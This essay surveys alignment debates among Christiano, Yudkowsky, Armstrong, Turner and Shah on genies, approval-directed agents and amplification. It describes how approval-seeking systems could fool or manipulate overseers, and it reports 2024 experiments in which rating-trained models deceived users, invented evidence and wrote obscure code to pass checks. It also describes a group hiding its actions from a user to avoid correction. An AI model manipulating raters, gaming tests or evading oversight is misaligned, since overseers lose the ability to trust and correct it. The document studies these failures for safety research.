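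The article gives several reasons why a genie might be safer. It can ask its users questions before and during a task, and it needs only as much power as the task requires. It may also be easier to explain "cure cancer", including the side effects to avoid, than to explain everything people value. The article describes the gain as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The obvious disadvantage is that whoever gives the orders faces continuing temptation. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) reported that MIRI and related organisations had recently become more interested in sponsoring technical work on genies. Its example was an AI that can paint all cars pink without filling the future with pink-painted cars.

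Christiano began by questioning the category of "genie". He wrote that if a genie is a system that relies mainly on humans to see which short-term strategies lead to long-term value, then all act-based agents are genies. He considered it a key fact that these humans would be working with other genies.

Yudkowsky replied that a genie leaves the long-range forecasting to people and carries out the short-term goals they have chosen. An act-based agent, as he understood it, would do that forecasting itself, as part of predicting which short-term strategies people would approve.

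Christiano asked whether the only difference was that people supply the genie's short-term objective, whereas the act-based agent learns what objective they would have supplied. He thought having people supply the objective added "relatively little safety at a great cost". He saw the main extra risk of the act-based agent as predicting people badly, and he expected most such errors to be harmless if the people behaved responsibly.

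This puzzled Yudkowsky, who was instead comparing a genie with a sovereign. The genie takes short-term objectives from humans, tries to avoid unnecessary effects, and describes its plans for them to check before it acts. The sovereign decides for itself what would be good in the long term. He thought it very plausible that the genie would be much easier to build safely. He also gave some probability to the opposite case, in which nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies, and building a sovereign adds only 1% to that difficulty.

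### The pseudo-genie

To return to comparing genies with act-based agents, Christiano described how to turn any genie into the act-based agent most like it. Whenever the genie would consult a human, the converted system consults one only with a small probability. The rest of the time, it predicts what the human would say and behaves as if the human had said it. Christiano called this converted system a pseudo-genie.

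He gave two reasons for preferring it. First, a genie needs a person to make every medium-term or long-term decision, and the burden can grow exponentially if people have to consult other genies to make those decisions. For example, if each decision rests on three others, and each of those on three more, one decision at the top requires a total of 364 human decisions by the fifth level down. Second, he did not see how a machine could carry out instructions safely unless it could already predict its user well. To obey "do no harm", it has to predict what the user would call harm.

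Yudkowsky thought that some parts of what people want are much easier to learn than others. He imagined that a cautious genie might make a burrito safely with no idea what humans would conclude about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. Instead of following "do no harm", the genie could try to avoid needless effects and report any large effects it expected, even if this meant some pointless caution and checks. He did not think this was trivial, because a naive version could end with the whole universe arranged to minimise "impact".

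He guessed that Christiano, influenced by the algorithms of the decade, thought everything labelled "predicting humans" was equally difficult, though he said this was probably a strawman. Christiano agreed that it was, and wrote that machines could already predict people in some ways but would not be able to in others until humans were obsolete.

### Which errors would be dangerous

Christiano also expected the pseudo-genie to make errors, but he denied that they would be the kind that worried both him and Yudkowsky, in which a machine intelligently pursues alien goals. He argued that anyone who thinks mispredicting people is catastrophic has to explain how the misprediction leads to catastrophe. He thought that if the machine at least understands that human values are what humans want, its other mistakes will make it do things people don't quite want for a while, much like any other error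 at a task.

Christiano used his own death as an example. He fully expected a pseudo-genie not to predict that he would give instructions that would predictably get him killed, except in exceptional circumstances or where he had agreed to die. He thought a crude model of people was enough for this, as in his essay on act-based agents. He asked whether Yudkowsky disagreed, and whether losing control of one's machines was so much subtler than dying that a predictor was more likely to miss it.

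In the same comment, he said he thought a classifier could learn to spot instructions with even a 1% chance of a vigorous human objection, and that it would then catch most of the instructions a person really would object to. But he assumed the classifier would examine predicted human instructions. He conceded that if something optimised plans to get past the classifier, "then indeed something may go wrong", though he thought this should never happen.

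The assumption matters because a large search can find the classifier's rare mistakes. Suppose the classifier misses one objectionable instruction in a thousand. People rarely give such instructions, so an accurate prediction of a person will rarely produce one that the classifier misses. A planner that generates 100,000 objectionable plans gets about 100 past it. If the planner then picks the surviving plan that best meets some other target, and harmful plans meet that target best, it will pick one of those 100.

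Yudkowsky answered that they did disagree. His main reason, for advanced genies, was that he was not convinced that everything that kills the user would be a prediction error. He thought an approval-directed design might correctly predict that the overseer would approve a proposal that kills him, because "other optimization pressures sought out a case where you'd approve something extreme by mistake".

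An agent might have to stop an epidemic, with an overseer who would approve of a vaccine after reading the trial data. The vaccine causes fatal organ damage ten years later, but nothing in the data would lead him to suspect this. The agent predicts his approval perfectly, and a better model of him would only make it more confident.

Yudkowsky also predicted that Christiano would write down a design, Yudkowsky would point to a proposal that fools the overseer, and Christiano would then mention a further feature that prevents it. If Christiano ever specified a design completely, Yudkowsky expected that he would think it killed its operator, that Christiano would disagree, and that mathematics alone could not settle the disagreement. He wrote that a useful design that would kill someone only after making a factual error would solve the whole problem of friendly AI in principle, so he could not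 simply grant that Christiano had one.

Christiano was partly defending a different system from the one Yudkowsky was attacking. As Ryan Carey described, a pseudo-genie predicts what instruction a person would give, while an approval-directed agent searches for the best-rated action. Christiano had said earlier in the thread that approval direction might raise concerns that imitation does not, but he treated those concerns, which were Yudkowsky's main objection, as a separate matter.

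### The weak claim and the strong claim

Christiano then restated his position as two claims about the pseudo-genie. The weak claim was that it will not fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed catastrophically. The reasoning behind it runs as follows:

1. The original genie behaves safely when humans are involved.
2. The pseudo-genie differs from it only in acting on predicted human responses most of the time.
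3. If the predicted responses match the real ones, the two systems do the same things.
4. A catastrophe must therefore come either from a wrong prediction or from a fault that the genie already had.

Christiano's strong claim was that if the human behaves sensibly, the bad prediction must seem obviously and badly wrong. This also assumes that reasonable errors do not cause catastrophes, a premise he meant the example of his own death to support. He set aside one exception, which was that the AI might make absurd predictions if it believed it was in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence was about to replace the human.

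Yudkowsky (2015) replied on 31 December and came close to accepting the weak claim. He thought he and Christiano were "probably on mostly the same page" about it, provided that the change did not disturb anything else. It could do so, for example, because a person who answers one question in a hundred has no memory of the other 99, and may answer differently from someone who has been following all along. This raises a doubt about the third step, since the response to copy is the one given by a person who has seen the whole conversation. Yudkowsky also asked that the claim not count "mindcrime" as a catastrophe, his term for harm to simulated people whom a machine might create to make its predictions.

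He nevertheless expected most attempts at the conversion to fail. The genies he thought people should build would be unable to predict their users with known reliability at the most critical moments. If someone did have a genie that could reliably predict every order it received, he thought turning it into an acceptable pseudo-genie would probably take much less work than building the genie had.

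### The ten barrels

Yudkowsky's main reservation about the strong claim was about the words "obviously and badly wrong". He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into and the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the human says "red". The tenth holds white balls. The AI predicts "red", and the human is appalled, because red is nothing like white. The error is obvious to the human, but the prediction seems reasonable to an observer who knows only the first nine answers.

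The contents of the barrels stand for what Yudkowsky called reflectively stable degrees of freedom. Two intelligent agents can differ on such matters, which include basic values and how to respond to blackmail, without either having a reason, by its own standards, to change. A person's views on nine of them may not reveal his view on the tenth. Yudkowsky thought a new and critical case of this kind was exactly why humans should be kept involved.

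This weakens Christiano's reply that an AI only has to notice when a prediction is bad or uncertain, because the AI can see nothing that sets the tenth barrel apart. But it does not show that the resulting error would be fatal. In another discussion, Christiano argued that an act-based agent can use the wrong decision theory for a while and still end up with the right one, because it defers to humans who can correct it. He regarded this as a central advantage of his approach. It works if the agent's deference to humans is not itself affected by an error of this kind.

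### Small omissions that add up

Yudkowsky worried more about errors too small to notice individually. He imagined something important that a human would say at least once in a hundred rounds of commands. In any single round the human probably won't say it, so leaving it out is a reasonable prediction each time, but leaving it out of all hundred rounds would be catastrophic.

If the human has a 1% chance of giving a certain warning in each round, independently of the other rounds, the probability that he gives it at least once in 100 rounds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A pseudo-genie that always acts on his most likely response never receives the warning. If it consults the real human in one round out of a hundred, its chance of receiving the warning during the run is still only about 1%.

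A predictor that samples its responses in proportion to their probability would avoid this failure, because it would give the warning as often as the human does. But it would have to estimate a small probability accurately. If it estimated the chance of a warning at 0.5% per round, an error of only half a percentage point, the warning would be missing from 61% of runs instead of 37%.

Yudkowsky gave another version in which the genie has a human check its work from ten different angles. Suppose the human has a 60% chance of missing the problem on each check. If the checks are independent, he misses it on all ten only 0.6% of the time, but a predictor that picks the most likely result will always predict that he does. Yudkowsky thought this exact case was unlikely, since a person who misses a problem from one angle will probably miss it from others. In that case, the real genie would probably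 fail too.

Yudkowsky also anticipated that Christiano would answer the hundred rounds by saying that a human who has not given the warning by round 99 will almost certainly give it in round 100, so a prediction that omits it then is badly wrong. He replied that a system only somewhat good at predicting people might make that mistake, and that there may be no final round. Things could get slowly worse over a million simulated rounds without the omission standing out in any of them.

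This is his best argument against the strong claim, because in it a catastrophe follows even though each prediction is reasonable. Its strength depends on whether real people become more likely to object as things get worse. A user who sees his affairs deteriorate usually speaks up, but the pseudo-genie also has to predict that objection, and for a person who is not actually watching.

Yudkowsky ended by comparing safe AI to a space shuttle that one O-ring at the wrong temperature can destroy. He suggested that Christiano did not share his sense that small structural faults add up to disaster. Christiano agreed that they differed about the probability of disaster, but thought their practical disagreements came more from different approaches to research. He called the claim about the pseudo-genie one step of ten in the act-based approach. He cared about it because it offered a fairly clear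 research path from a safe genie to a system that no longer needed constant human involvement.

### Better judges for a maximiser

Christiano's *In defense of maximization*, on Arbital, directly addresses the search for mistakes. It describes a system that proposes a sequence of actions and usually carries them out without human involvement. Occasionally, the overseer reviews an action before the system takes it. The system chooses every action to maximize the approval that action would receive if the overseer reviewed it.

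He stated the case against this design forcefully. Approval is a stand-in for good consequences, and the two are especially likely to diverge at the extremes. The best-rated action might be one that the overseer misunderstands and expects to have impossibly good results. The most persuasive argument for an action might exploit human weaknesses. In an extreme case, merely displaying the proposal might compromise the overseer's computer and let the system take over the approval signal. He wrote that it would be unfortunate to build something that searches for these failures, as an approval-maximiser does.

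Christiano's first answer was that the overseer rates actions rather than their consequences, so the system has no reason to look for a strange outcome that technically satisfies a goal. That leaves deliberate misunderstandings and attacks on the overseer, which Christiano considered less troubling and apparently much easier to deal with. But these matter most in a dispute about manipulation, so his answer reduces the general problem without doing much about manipulation itself.

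Christiano also proposed giving the overseer help from AI systems about as capable as the agent. They could point out misunderstandings, raise the strongest objections to a proposal, or correct errors in the overseer's reasoning. The overseer could moderate an argument between two agents that favoured different proposals, instead of judging each proposal on its own. In the epidemic example, a rival agent that knew about the organ damage would have a reason to tell the overseer.

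In Christiano's arrangement, a misleading proposal must get past a critic that gains by exposing it. But both rivals are looking for whatever persuades the overseer, so either can exploit his weaknesses. A false objection helps the critic as much as a true one if the overseer finds it convincing. The arrangement makes honesty more likely to win only if exposing a trick is easier than carrying one out, which Christiano did not try to prove in the essay.

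Criticism also comes too late if a proposal does its damage as soon as the overseer looks at it. For such cases, according to Arbital, Christiano suggested having slightly weaker AI systems look for flaws in the approval process. The overseer could then repair them before the stronger system proposed anything.

Christiano concluded that these protections seemed plausibly sufficient, and he had no credible, concrete scenario in which maximising approval was especially problematic. He would still have been more comfortable with a system that did not look for clever ways to exploit its users.

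### An agent that is approval-directed inside

Christiano's last answer was that, if possible, the agent's internal reasoning should itself be approval-directed. At each step of its thinking, the agent would do what the overseer would most approve of, and the overseer would try not to approve of any step in which the agent looks for ways to exploit him.

Suppose Arthur is writing a report for Hugh. His reasoning might include suggesting sentences, deciding which suggestions to pursue and choosing a final version. He could also look for wording that would distract Hugh from the report's worst flaw. Hugh would not approve of that step, so Arthur does not take it, and he never has to resist a misleading report that would get a high rating. Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* quotes Christiano's explanation that actions which get reported approval but not real approval "don't lead to approval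 for approved reasons".

Something still has to choose the steps, and if a routine inside Arthur does this by comparing possible thoughts and picking the one Hugh would rate highest, that routine is also a maximiser. Christiano acknowledged that the process has to stop somewhere, and suggested that it could end with routines weaker than the overseer. A weak routine is much less likely to find a way to fool a cleverer overseer.

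Rice also quotes a commenter who was not persuaded. Approval direction is supposed to avoid picking whatever gets the highest score, because the overseer disapproves of choosing that way. But the commenter wrote that unless somebody specifies the mathematics the agent will use instead, approval direction may reduce to "something like argmax with the same sort of problems". Rice's own doubt was that act-based agents might turn out to be goal-directed, with the overseer's approval as the goal.

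The earlier invented numbers illustrate what internal approval might achieve. If a routine compares only ten thoughts at a time, and one thought in 100,000 would fool Hugh, each choice is very safe. But an agent that makes a million such choices will still encounter about 100 thoughts that would fool him. Breaking the search into small pieces does not by itself make mistakes rarer. It helps if mistakenly approving one thought does much less damage than mistakenly approving a whole plan, and if later steps can catch the mistake. Christiano needed both to be true, and here too he thought the biggest question was how the agent would work inside.

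### The debate about graders

The objection came up again in late 2022, in a debate between the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Rohin Shah. Turner criticised designs in which one component, the actor, proposes plans and another, the grader, evaluates them. He used the example of an AI meant to make diamonds.

Suppose training succeeds completely and produces an actor that wants only high grades. If some plan would trick the grader into forecasting an enormous number of diamonds, the actor wants that plan, even if the grader sincerely cares about diamonds. An agent that itself valued diamonds would reject the plan because the plan would not produce any. Turner thought his criticism applied to approval-directed agents, with approval in place of diamonds.

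Shah asked Turner to define the class of agents he was criticising. Turner had sketched his preferred agent in pseudocode. It repeatedly samples changes to its plan, predicts their consequences and keeps the changes that increase the expected number of diamonds. To Shah, this looked like another search for whatever an evaluator scores highly. He wanted a definition that included approval-directed agents and systems built by amplification but excluded Turner's agent. He also wanted a reason to expect disaster from the included systems that did not apply equally to Turner's agent.

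Turner offered several definitions but said he didn't think any was sufficient. In his fuller answer, he argued that training an actor by rewarding it for raising a grader's output also teaches it tricks that work on that grader, so it will readily come up with plans such as studying how the grader works. An agent rewarded in training for producing diamonds has had no such practice. It might stumble on a plan that fools its own evaluation, but it would not be looking for one.

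Shah did not really dispute these details but did not see how they changed the conclusion. In his view, strong selection causes trouble whenever its target is slightly wrong. The trouble with a grader is that the agent tricks it, while an agent that acts on its own values may have been trained into the wrong ones. Someone who prefers the second design has to compare these two risks, and Shah thought Turner had left one out. He also pointed out that a grader can evaluate whether a plan will trick or replace it, and grade the plan low if so.

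Turner's argument is most convincing against an agent that training has rewarded for the ratings it actually receives. It applies less clearly to Christiano's Arthur, who tries to do what a hypothetical Hugh would rate highly. Arthur has no reason to seize the real rating terminal, but he could still benefit from a plan that the hypothetical Hugh would mistakenly rate highly. Internal approval direction was supposed to keep him from looking for such plans, while Turner's agent avoids them by caring about something other than approval. Neither Christiano nor Turner had shown how to train a system to do either reliably.

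### What happens when models train on ratings

Christiano had hoped that experiments would settle much of this. In a separate comment on Arbital, evidently in reply to Yudkowsky's list of problems for genies, he wrote that he wanted to turn almost all of them into learning problems. For example, a human would reject plans with huge side effects, and the agent would learn to avoid such effects. He thought experiments would have to show which parts were hard to learn, and he hoped that he and Yudkowsky could at least agree on that.

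Yudkowsky worried that no experiment would test their disagreement before it was too late. If simple systems behaved badly, Christiano could say that better predictions would fix the problem. If they behaved well, Yudkowsky could say that the test problems were too similar to the training problems and that the crucial assumption was still untested. Yudkowsky did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

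In 2024, two groups trained language models on ratings that the models' output actually received, which is not what Christiano had proposed. Their experiments are therefore a poor test of approval direction as a whole, but they show fairly directly whether a model optimised for ratings finds the raters' mistakes.

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied training on user feedback, such as a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. They trained a small model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, on conversations with simulated users played by other language models. The settings included therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, and political questions. The model reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when this earned better feedback. In one conversation, it encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through his working week.

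The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable to these tactics. The model learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. An overseer who checked 50 random conversations would see one with a vulnerable user on average, and would have a 36% chance of seeing none. The researchers also tried adding safety training and filtering out bad responses with another language model. These measures helped in some settings and backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler.

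Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of tuning a model towards responses that people prefer. Human judges then had between three and ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with the known answers.

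After training, the models were better at convincing people that they were right, but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and by 18.3 on the programming task. Without being asked to, the model trained on the reading task learned to select or invent evidence for its answers, and the model trained on the programming task learned to write code that was harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that a person in a hurry would try. The researchers also tried a method that detects models with deliberately planted deceptive behaviour, but it did not work on these models.

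The study by Wen and colleagues bears more directly on Yudkowsky's objection. Its judges approved flawed answers because they could not see what was wrong with them in the time they had, not because the answers had altered their values or bribed them. Judging the answers beforehand, as proposals, probably would not have helped. More time might have, or an assistant that pointed out the invented evidence, which is the kind of help Christiano wanted overseers to have. Williams and colleagues' simulated users are closer to the problem that judging in advance was meant to solve, though a user who wants to hear that he should take the drug might approve of that advice beforehand as well.

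Both experiments used small models and short interactions, and the simulated users in the first may have been easier to please than real people. Rougher evidence comes from a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

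## Whether an overseer built from many assistants can be fooled

Christiano hoped amplification would give the overseer enough help to find flaws like those the judges in Wen and colleagues' study missed. He argued that the amplified group could be smarter than the assistant it was training. Even if amplification failed, he thought the overseer could be only slightly less smart than the assistant.

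Yudkowsky doubted that an overseer built from many assistants would be either capable or safe. He wrote his reasons on 16 March 2018, and LessWrong published them that May as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs. MIRI also published a copy. Yudkowsky warned that he might be criticising a "straw misunderstanding", and he did not claim he could state Christiano's view in a way Christiano would accept. His general complaint was that Christiano's answers tended to settle part of one objection while making another worse. He could not see any single version of the scheme in which everything worked at once. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, but not with his account of Christiano's current views.

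### Good people in a bureaucracy

Yudkowsky started from the premise, which he expected Christiano to grant, that a system may not be aligned even if all its parts are. "Aligned" here means trying to do what users want.

He illustrated this by reversing a thought experiment of the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined an English-speaking man who follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols and produces good Chinese replies without understanding any of them. Yudkowsky held that the whole system can understand Chinese even if the man inside does not. But then the man has no control over the replies. If the system orders a meal, he cannot make it order the dish he likes, because he does not know which symbols stand for food.

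Yudkowsky pressed Christiano to describe what a large group of assistants would look like before training compressed it into a single fast assistant. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, though none of them has any idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He thought an agent's good intentions could affect only what the agent understands. If kind and honest people operated a computer's parts by hand, their kindness would not carry over to the program. Letting them depart from the rules whenever they saw fit would not help, because they could not tell which departures would do good.

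Christiano replied that his argument did not depend on aligned parts adding up to an aligned whole. He thought misalignment resulted from "specific optimization pressures in the system that create trouble". He wanted to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them to add capability without adding harmful optimisation, and then repeat this. A critic in the comments objected that such pressures always exist, since even ordinary people acting on someone else's behalf have interests of their own. Christiano answered that removing the pressures was his goal and that he had not claimed to have achieved it. He was still struggling with several of them, including ideas that spread through the group simply because they are good at spreading.

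Christiano's essay *Universality and security amplification* had already given an example of how a well-meaning group can go wrong. The group asks one member "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values. It then asks another member "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions seem harmless, but the description is only approximate, and the second member looks for whatever behavior scores best by it, even when the high score comes from an error in the description. William Saunders, who discussed the example with Christiano, pointed out that the group would then have a reason to hide what it was doing from the user, who might correct it.

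This is the incentive that Soares and colleagues found in an agent with the wrong utility function, but here it arises in a group with no bad members. Christiano recommended asking what the group should do given its best guess about the user's values, so that the members take into account that the guess may be wrong and the user can improve it. He admitted that, besides being sensible, members would have to know which kinds of optimisation make a group resist correction, and he called this an important unsolved theoretical problem. This is a large concession to Yudkowsky, who had asked for such an extra assumption.

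One reader compared the scheme with companies, which produce more than any single person could and are usually only moderately misaligned. He credited this to executives who understand the whole picture fairly well. The comparison supports Christiano if his group can have such people at the top, but Yudkowsky if the work is too complicated for anyone who lives for a day to grasp even in outline.

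### Inventing mathematics in one-day shifts

Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error (its second derivatives) without computing the full table of those derivatives. He imagined agents who know only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of their one day, and asked how any number of them could invent the method without, in effect, running by hand a powerful AI program that none of them understood. He chose an example with no everyday metaphor. Someone can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but he thought nobody could explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for an engineer who didn't know calculus to use it.

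The one-day limit came from the training method. As Yudkowsky understood it, designers could not collect enough examples if each person had to work for a month. He believed the first agents would be less intelligent than an average human, and he was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 living for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel. He was much happier with a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos, which he thought "could do nice things".

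Christiano had offered the Go program AlphaGo as a model of amplification. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, trains a network to predict what the search will find, and then searches again with the improved network. Yudkowsky agreed that this works, but said it works because the rules of Go determine who has won. He contrasted it with a network that plays slightly better the longer it runs, up to some limit. Designers could train a second network to start where the first one is after 100 steps, but it would still never pass that limit, because there is no outside score to measure whether its moves are improving. Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than a human who thinks for as long as they like. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected that even people who each had little time would eventually reach good enough answers.

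In the comments, Christiano and another participant tried to work out how finely work can be divided before it becomes impossible. The other participant thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. Together they would work for about 1,900 years. But he doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless they acted as "human transistors", people who carry out steps of a computation they do not understand.

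He attributed the difference to the time a newcomer needs to catch up. If learning what his predecessors found takes a day or two, he can spend most of a week on new work but has no time for it in ten minutes. Another commenter thought a week might not be enough, because on the most interesting scientific problems a newcomer could spend all of it absorbing earlier work.

Christiano answered that no single person has to hold all the knowledge. One person could work with the idea of "the theory that satisfies both A and B" while a second handles A and a third handles B. He claimed that a group could distribute anything that people can express formally, including calculus, and that intuition mainly helps people reach the same conclusions faster. This answer is plausible for finished mathematics, but it is less clear that it covers the invention of new concepts, which Yudkowsky's example required.

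### Winning approval from weak judges

Yudkowsky saw one way for the group to get around these limits. With enough members, it could in effect run an evolutionary search that keeps whatever the members approve of, and this might produce something much smarter than they are. His argument about manipulation was that if training rewards the result for getting high approval numbers from people with an IQ of 90 who live for a day, it would by default hack those people, "who are not secure systems".

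Amplification is supposed to prevent this manipulation by making the judge stronger than what it judges. Yudkowsky replies that the group's strength would then come from the process it runs, but its safety would still depend on weak individuals. The manipulation would begin as the selected kind described earlier, and could become the planned kind once the winning process is smart enough to model its judges.

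Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that when this happens "we're back to square one". He wrote that amplification works only if it can add capability without such optimisation. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can break thinking into parts, and he hoped to settle this by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running tests.

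Christiano gave a more detailed answer in the comments, where he separated finding a proposal from judging it. Some human solutions come from a flash of insight that nobody can break down. The group could replace the insight with a brute-force search through many candidate solutions, perhaps generated by imitating human guesses. He acknowledged that this introduces a powerful optimiser, which may turn up a candidate that attacks the evaluation. But the process that evaluates candidates can be much larger than the search that produces them. The group therefore needs a secure way to judge candidates, even if nobody can break down the insight that would have found them.

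Christiano treated theories about the world similarly. The group may find a set of mechanical calculations that predicts well without anyone knowing why, and these calculations may contain an optimization daemon, a process that pursues its own goals. He argued that a daemon has to reason about how to subvert the system, so the group can find it before using the theory if they can break down the task of understanding that reasoning. He expected this to be easier than the original problem, because the group has to repeat only the kinds of search that the daemon performs.

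Suppose, for illustration, that a search produces ten million bad designs, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of fooling a given checker. One checker will pass about 10,000 of them. If three checkers make mistakes independently and all three must approve a design, the expected number that get through falls to 0.01. But if the checkers are copies of one person, with the same blind spots, about 10,000 still get through. Christiano therefore needs checkers with different weaknesses, or a procedure that keeps each checker away from whatever would fool them.

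A commenter objected that brute-force search would make the system too slow to compete. Christiano replied that the full amplified process does not have to be fast, because designers use it only to define what the next assistant should learn. He accepted that he had only replaced the problem of finding a good solution with the problem of evaluating one securely.

### How the assistants could learn to steer the human

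Armstrong had raised a related worry a little earlier, in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018). Christiano hoped that each round of the loop would preserve alignment, but Armstrong thought this property was not well defined, because whether a system is aligned depends on its tasks and its powers. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it cannot influence which messages people send. Let T[n] be the tasks that assistant A[n] performs and P[n] the options available to it. Armstrong granted that designers could probably make A[n+1] behave well on T[n] with the options in P[n]. But they want to use A[n+1] for the larger tasks in T[n+1], with the wider options in P[n+1], and good behaviour in the first setting does not guarantee good behaviour in the second.

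Armstrong then compared the human in a late round to a king with all-seeing ministers. The human, H, is far too limited to study the problem himself, so he relies on assistants to summarise the evidence and predict what each policy would do. Their choice of words can push him to any decision. They can mislead him without lying by selecting which true statements to tell him, and a bias they all share can have the same effect as a conspiracy. Armstrong added that human preferences are often contradictory or vague, so perhaps every way of summarising the evidence would change what H wants.

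Armstrong also described how ordinary use could produce assistants that manipulate H. H asks several assistants, each with a different starting point, for a plan, and stops as soon as he sees one he likes. Distillation then trains the next assistant to quickly produce plans that H accepts. Armstrong thought that after only a few more rounds, by A[n+4] in his notation, the assistants would be extremely good at manipulating H, and H would have only those assistants to help him notice.

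Manipulative plans could become common within a few rounds. Suppose one plan in 100 is manipulative at first, H is five times as likely to accept a manipulative plan as an honest one, and each new assistant copies the mix of plans that H accepted. The odds of a manipulative plan then grow fivefold each round, from 1:99 to 625:99 after four rounds, or about 86% of plans. If H is instead half as likely to accept a manipulative plan as an honest one, the same process nearly eliminates manipulative plans. Armstrong's argument therefore depends on H being unable to recognise manipulation. He foresaw that H might look for corrupted assistants, but warned that this favours assistants that look uncorrupted, including corrupted ones that appear "more saintly than the saints".

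The human overseer could also be the manipulator. Armstrong imagined himself overseeing an early round, trusting his own judgement but distrusting the people who would oversee later, more powerful rounds. He might tell his assistants to find phrasing that would push those people in the right direction, and test it on himself. Even if his motives were entirely moral, distillation would pass the skill of manipulation on to the next assistant.

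Armstrong believed that designers could easily patch these two problems, but he did not trust a method that relies on patching until nobody can find another flaw. He was least sure of his last criticism, that a full solution to these problems would make the loop unnecessary. He could imagine the human and a moderately advanced assistant, such as A[10], working out human preferences better than people could alone. He would have written a very different post if he had thought people saw the loop as a tool for doing this.

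Dai replied that Armstrong had overlooked the role of corrigibility. As Dai understood it, Christiano hoped that small errors in learning corrigibility would do less harm than small errors in learning human values, but Dai added that this hope might be illusory. His reply addresses Armstrong's point about contradictory preferences better than the one about selection, because a disposition to help can also weaken if H keeps rewarding plans that flatter him.

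### Making the group harder to attack than its members

Christiano distinguished two ways a member of the group could fail. First, a person might have an irresistible urge to sabotage the work on one day in a million. A group can guard against this by having several people do each job, since they are very unlikely to fail together. Second, a person might be convinced by a clever argument. Having several copies of that person do the job doesn't help here, because the same argument will also convince the other copies. Christiano used "attack" for any sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, and "security amplification" for the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

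Christiano's solution was to show each member only small pieces of a question. Suppose every question has a measurable complexity. The group breaks a question into simpler parts until it reaches parts of complexity k₀, which are too simple to break down further. Let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. If kₐ is greater than k₀, the group can split any question complex enough to contain an attack, so that no member reads the whole of it. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on a person. Building a group out of such groups raises the threshold again, and this can be repeated until no feasible attack remains.

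To define complexity, Christiano imagined picking a question at random by any method that is not actively malicious. If μ(Q) is the probability of picking question Q, then

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

so rarer questions are more complex. Half the time, the random method picks some larger question and then one of the parts that come up in answering it. This makes a part simpler than the question it came from as long as many different questions could have produced it. "When did it happen?" might come up while someone works out whether an event caused the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 parts, a part is simpler than its parent when it drops about five bits of information, enough to leave more than 32 equally likely parents. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition and expected researchers to find a better one.

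Christiano then estimated how simple the parts would have to be. One person who invents a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people produce two million. A deliberate search for attacks might find them ten to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. He concluded that a team could easily test whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and he would have been surprised if the questions contained one. He felt "pretty safe" at 10⁸ questions and "pretty unsafe" at numbers like 10³⁰, but did not know where between them attacks would begin.

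If the vocabulary has 10,000 words, two words give 10⁸ combinations, and between seven and eight words give 10³⁰. A person who reads two words at a time is very hard to brainwash, but the group may still carry out an attack that no member ever sees. A reader who responded to Christiano's request for criticisms in 2018 pointed out that people who pass small pieces to one another can carry out any computation, and argued that the system as a whole therefore remains vulnerable to hostile input. The group can run a harmful program one step at a time without any member being corrupted or noticing anything odd. This is the same problem as in Yudkowsky's bureaucracy, except that this group is designed to limit what its members know.

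### What the group loses by reading in small pieces

The participants called a person who sees only tiny pieces of a task a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer may read as much of the task as he can in the time available, perhaps between fifteen minutes and a day. He can use everything he knows, including things he could not explain, but he is easier to fool. One corrupted member of the group can also corrupt others.

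Dai used translation to illustrate what a low-bandwidth overseer loses. In the French sentence "L'avocat est mûr", *avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado", and *mûr* can mean "ripe" or "mature". A fluent reader sees that the avocado is ripe. In a low-bandwidth group, one member sees *avocat* and reports two meanings, and another does the same for *mûr*. The group would get the sentence right if a third member asked whether people speak more often of ripe avocados or of mature lawyers, but somebody must know to ask that question. A translator resolves many such ambiguities using rules he cannot state, so he cannot give those rules to people who each see one word.

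Christiano accepted that the group would lose skills and proposed to "go on breaking tasks down anyway". After enough rounds, the group might not know French at all and would have to advise the user to consult a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common questions. Since the set of questions is finite, designers could in principle record a human's answer to each one and replace the human with a table. The scheme then depends on whether consulting the table enough times can produce arbitrarily intelligent behaviour. Christiano hoped the group could recover lost skills by learning from the outside world, for example from human translators.

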